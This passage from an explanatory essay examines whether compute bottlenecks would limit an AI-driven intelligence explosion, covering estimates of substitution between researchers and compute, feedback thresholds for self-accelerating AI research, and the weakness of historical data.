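Forethought replies that economists measured ρ where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, and a world with millions of AI researchers would be far outside that range. The measurements also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. It also argues that ρ tends to be closer to zero over longer periods, because firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more of them on the same chips.

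A sceptic could respond that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that efficiency doesn't increase their number. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments fell over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good argument against the strictest form of the bottleneck, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one, because the number of researchers was growing quickly at the same time and may have compensated for the fall in experiments.

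Forethought's author thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds a maximum pace below 10x implausible. He based this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers. He gives a 10–40% chance that algorithms alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. More recent theory hasn't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experimental compute could be a bottleneck but leaves it out of its model.

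### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI already helps AI research enough for progress to accelerate without growth in outside inputs. In the paper's model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

The first quantity is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because both grew about 3x a year. The second is how much AI capability rises with efficiency. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points. The third is the increase in research effort for each extra point, which has to be above 1 / 6.5 ≈ 15%.

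Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. At the threshold where AI progress starts to accelerate by itself, that upgrade alone would make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. The actual gain seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them 4 times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though they think the effect is growing.

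Both numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would mean only 4% a point. The threshold could also be too high. Another estimate they list has efficiency growing 10x a year, which would make the return to research ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

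Even below the threshold, feedback makes a slowdown milder by partly offsetting the growing difficulty of research. At 9% a point, the product of the three quantities is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59, which has the same effect in the research production function as lowering β by 59%. A β of 0.75 becomes about 0.31, and the five-year gain with constant compute rises from 8.8x to about 25x. If the product reached 1, the effective β would be zero and efficiency would keep tripling every year.

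That calculation assumes that AI helps equally with every part of research, but AI could easily produce only a brief spurt of progress. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so the overall gain is just under 2x, and any further progress has to come from the other stage. Some components also have a ceiling. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. The agents in METR's speedrun tests, which found easy improvements and then stalled, fit this pattern.

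Researchers may also look for different methods once compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that past inventions may have favoured large training runs because runs kept growing. Under a long-term limit on compute, researchers would have more reason to develop methods that suit the runs available to them. Historical data would then understate the prospects at constant compute.

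### Why past data barely separate labour from compute

All these projections depend on how much each input contributed to past progress, which is hard to estimate because researchers and compute increased together. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier laboratories grew 2x to 3x a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3x.

Suppose research effort is L^α × E^(1−α), where L is labour, E is compute and α is the weight of labour. If both inputs triple every year, effort triples whatever α is, so past growth can't be used to estimate α. But α matters a lot if compute stops growing while AI labour keeps tripling. If λ/β is 1, efficiency would then eventually grow by a factor of 3^α a year, which is 2.1x if α is 0.67, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues use, and 1.25x if α is 0.2.

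The same problem affects β and λ. Steady growth determines only their ratio, as Erdil and colleagues explain. If efficiency and experimental compute both triple each year, the ratio is 1, which is consistent with both β = λ = 0.25 and β = λ = 0.75. If compute then stayed level, efficiency would grow 32x over five years in the first case and 8.8x in the second. More years of the same steady trend would not help distinguish them.

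Compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, which offers another way to separate the role of labour from that of compute. If laboratories respond by buying far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by estimating the elasticity of substitution from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other and below 1 when each limits the other.

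The 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions about whether compute would be a hard bottleneck, depending on how compute is measured. Measuring it directly gives an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58, which suggests that it would not be. Measuring it by the number of experiments it could support at the size of the latest models gives −0.10, since models grew so quickly that those experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers would be useless without more large experiments.

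The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute at every laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. Different definitions may explain part of that gap. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but a change over time could distort both results, especially the one based on large experiments. The staff numbers include people who do no research.

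Research input is hard to measure in other fields too. Erdil and colleagues recount that Bloom and colleagues had to drop the falling price of light from their study because they couldn't count all the research on generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that contributed to it. Erdil and colleagues add that in practice a model with a measured research input often fits no better than one in which research input has no effect.

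Better evidence requires cases where labour and compute change separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much of each a team gets, or vary AI labour instead of human labour to save money. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The pauses of 2026 also changed the two inputs separately, since OpenAI restricted experiments while Anthropic moved engineers to other work. If both companies published what their researchers found during the pauses and how much compute they used, outsiders could make a rough first comparison.
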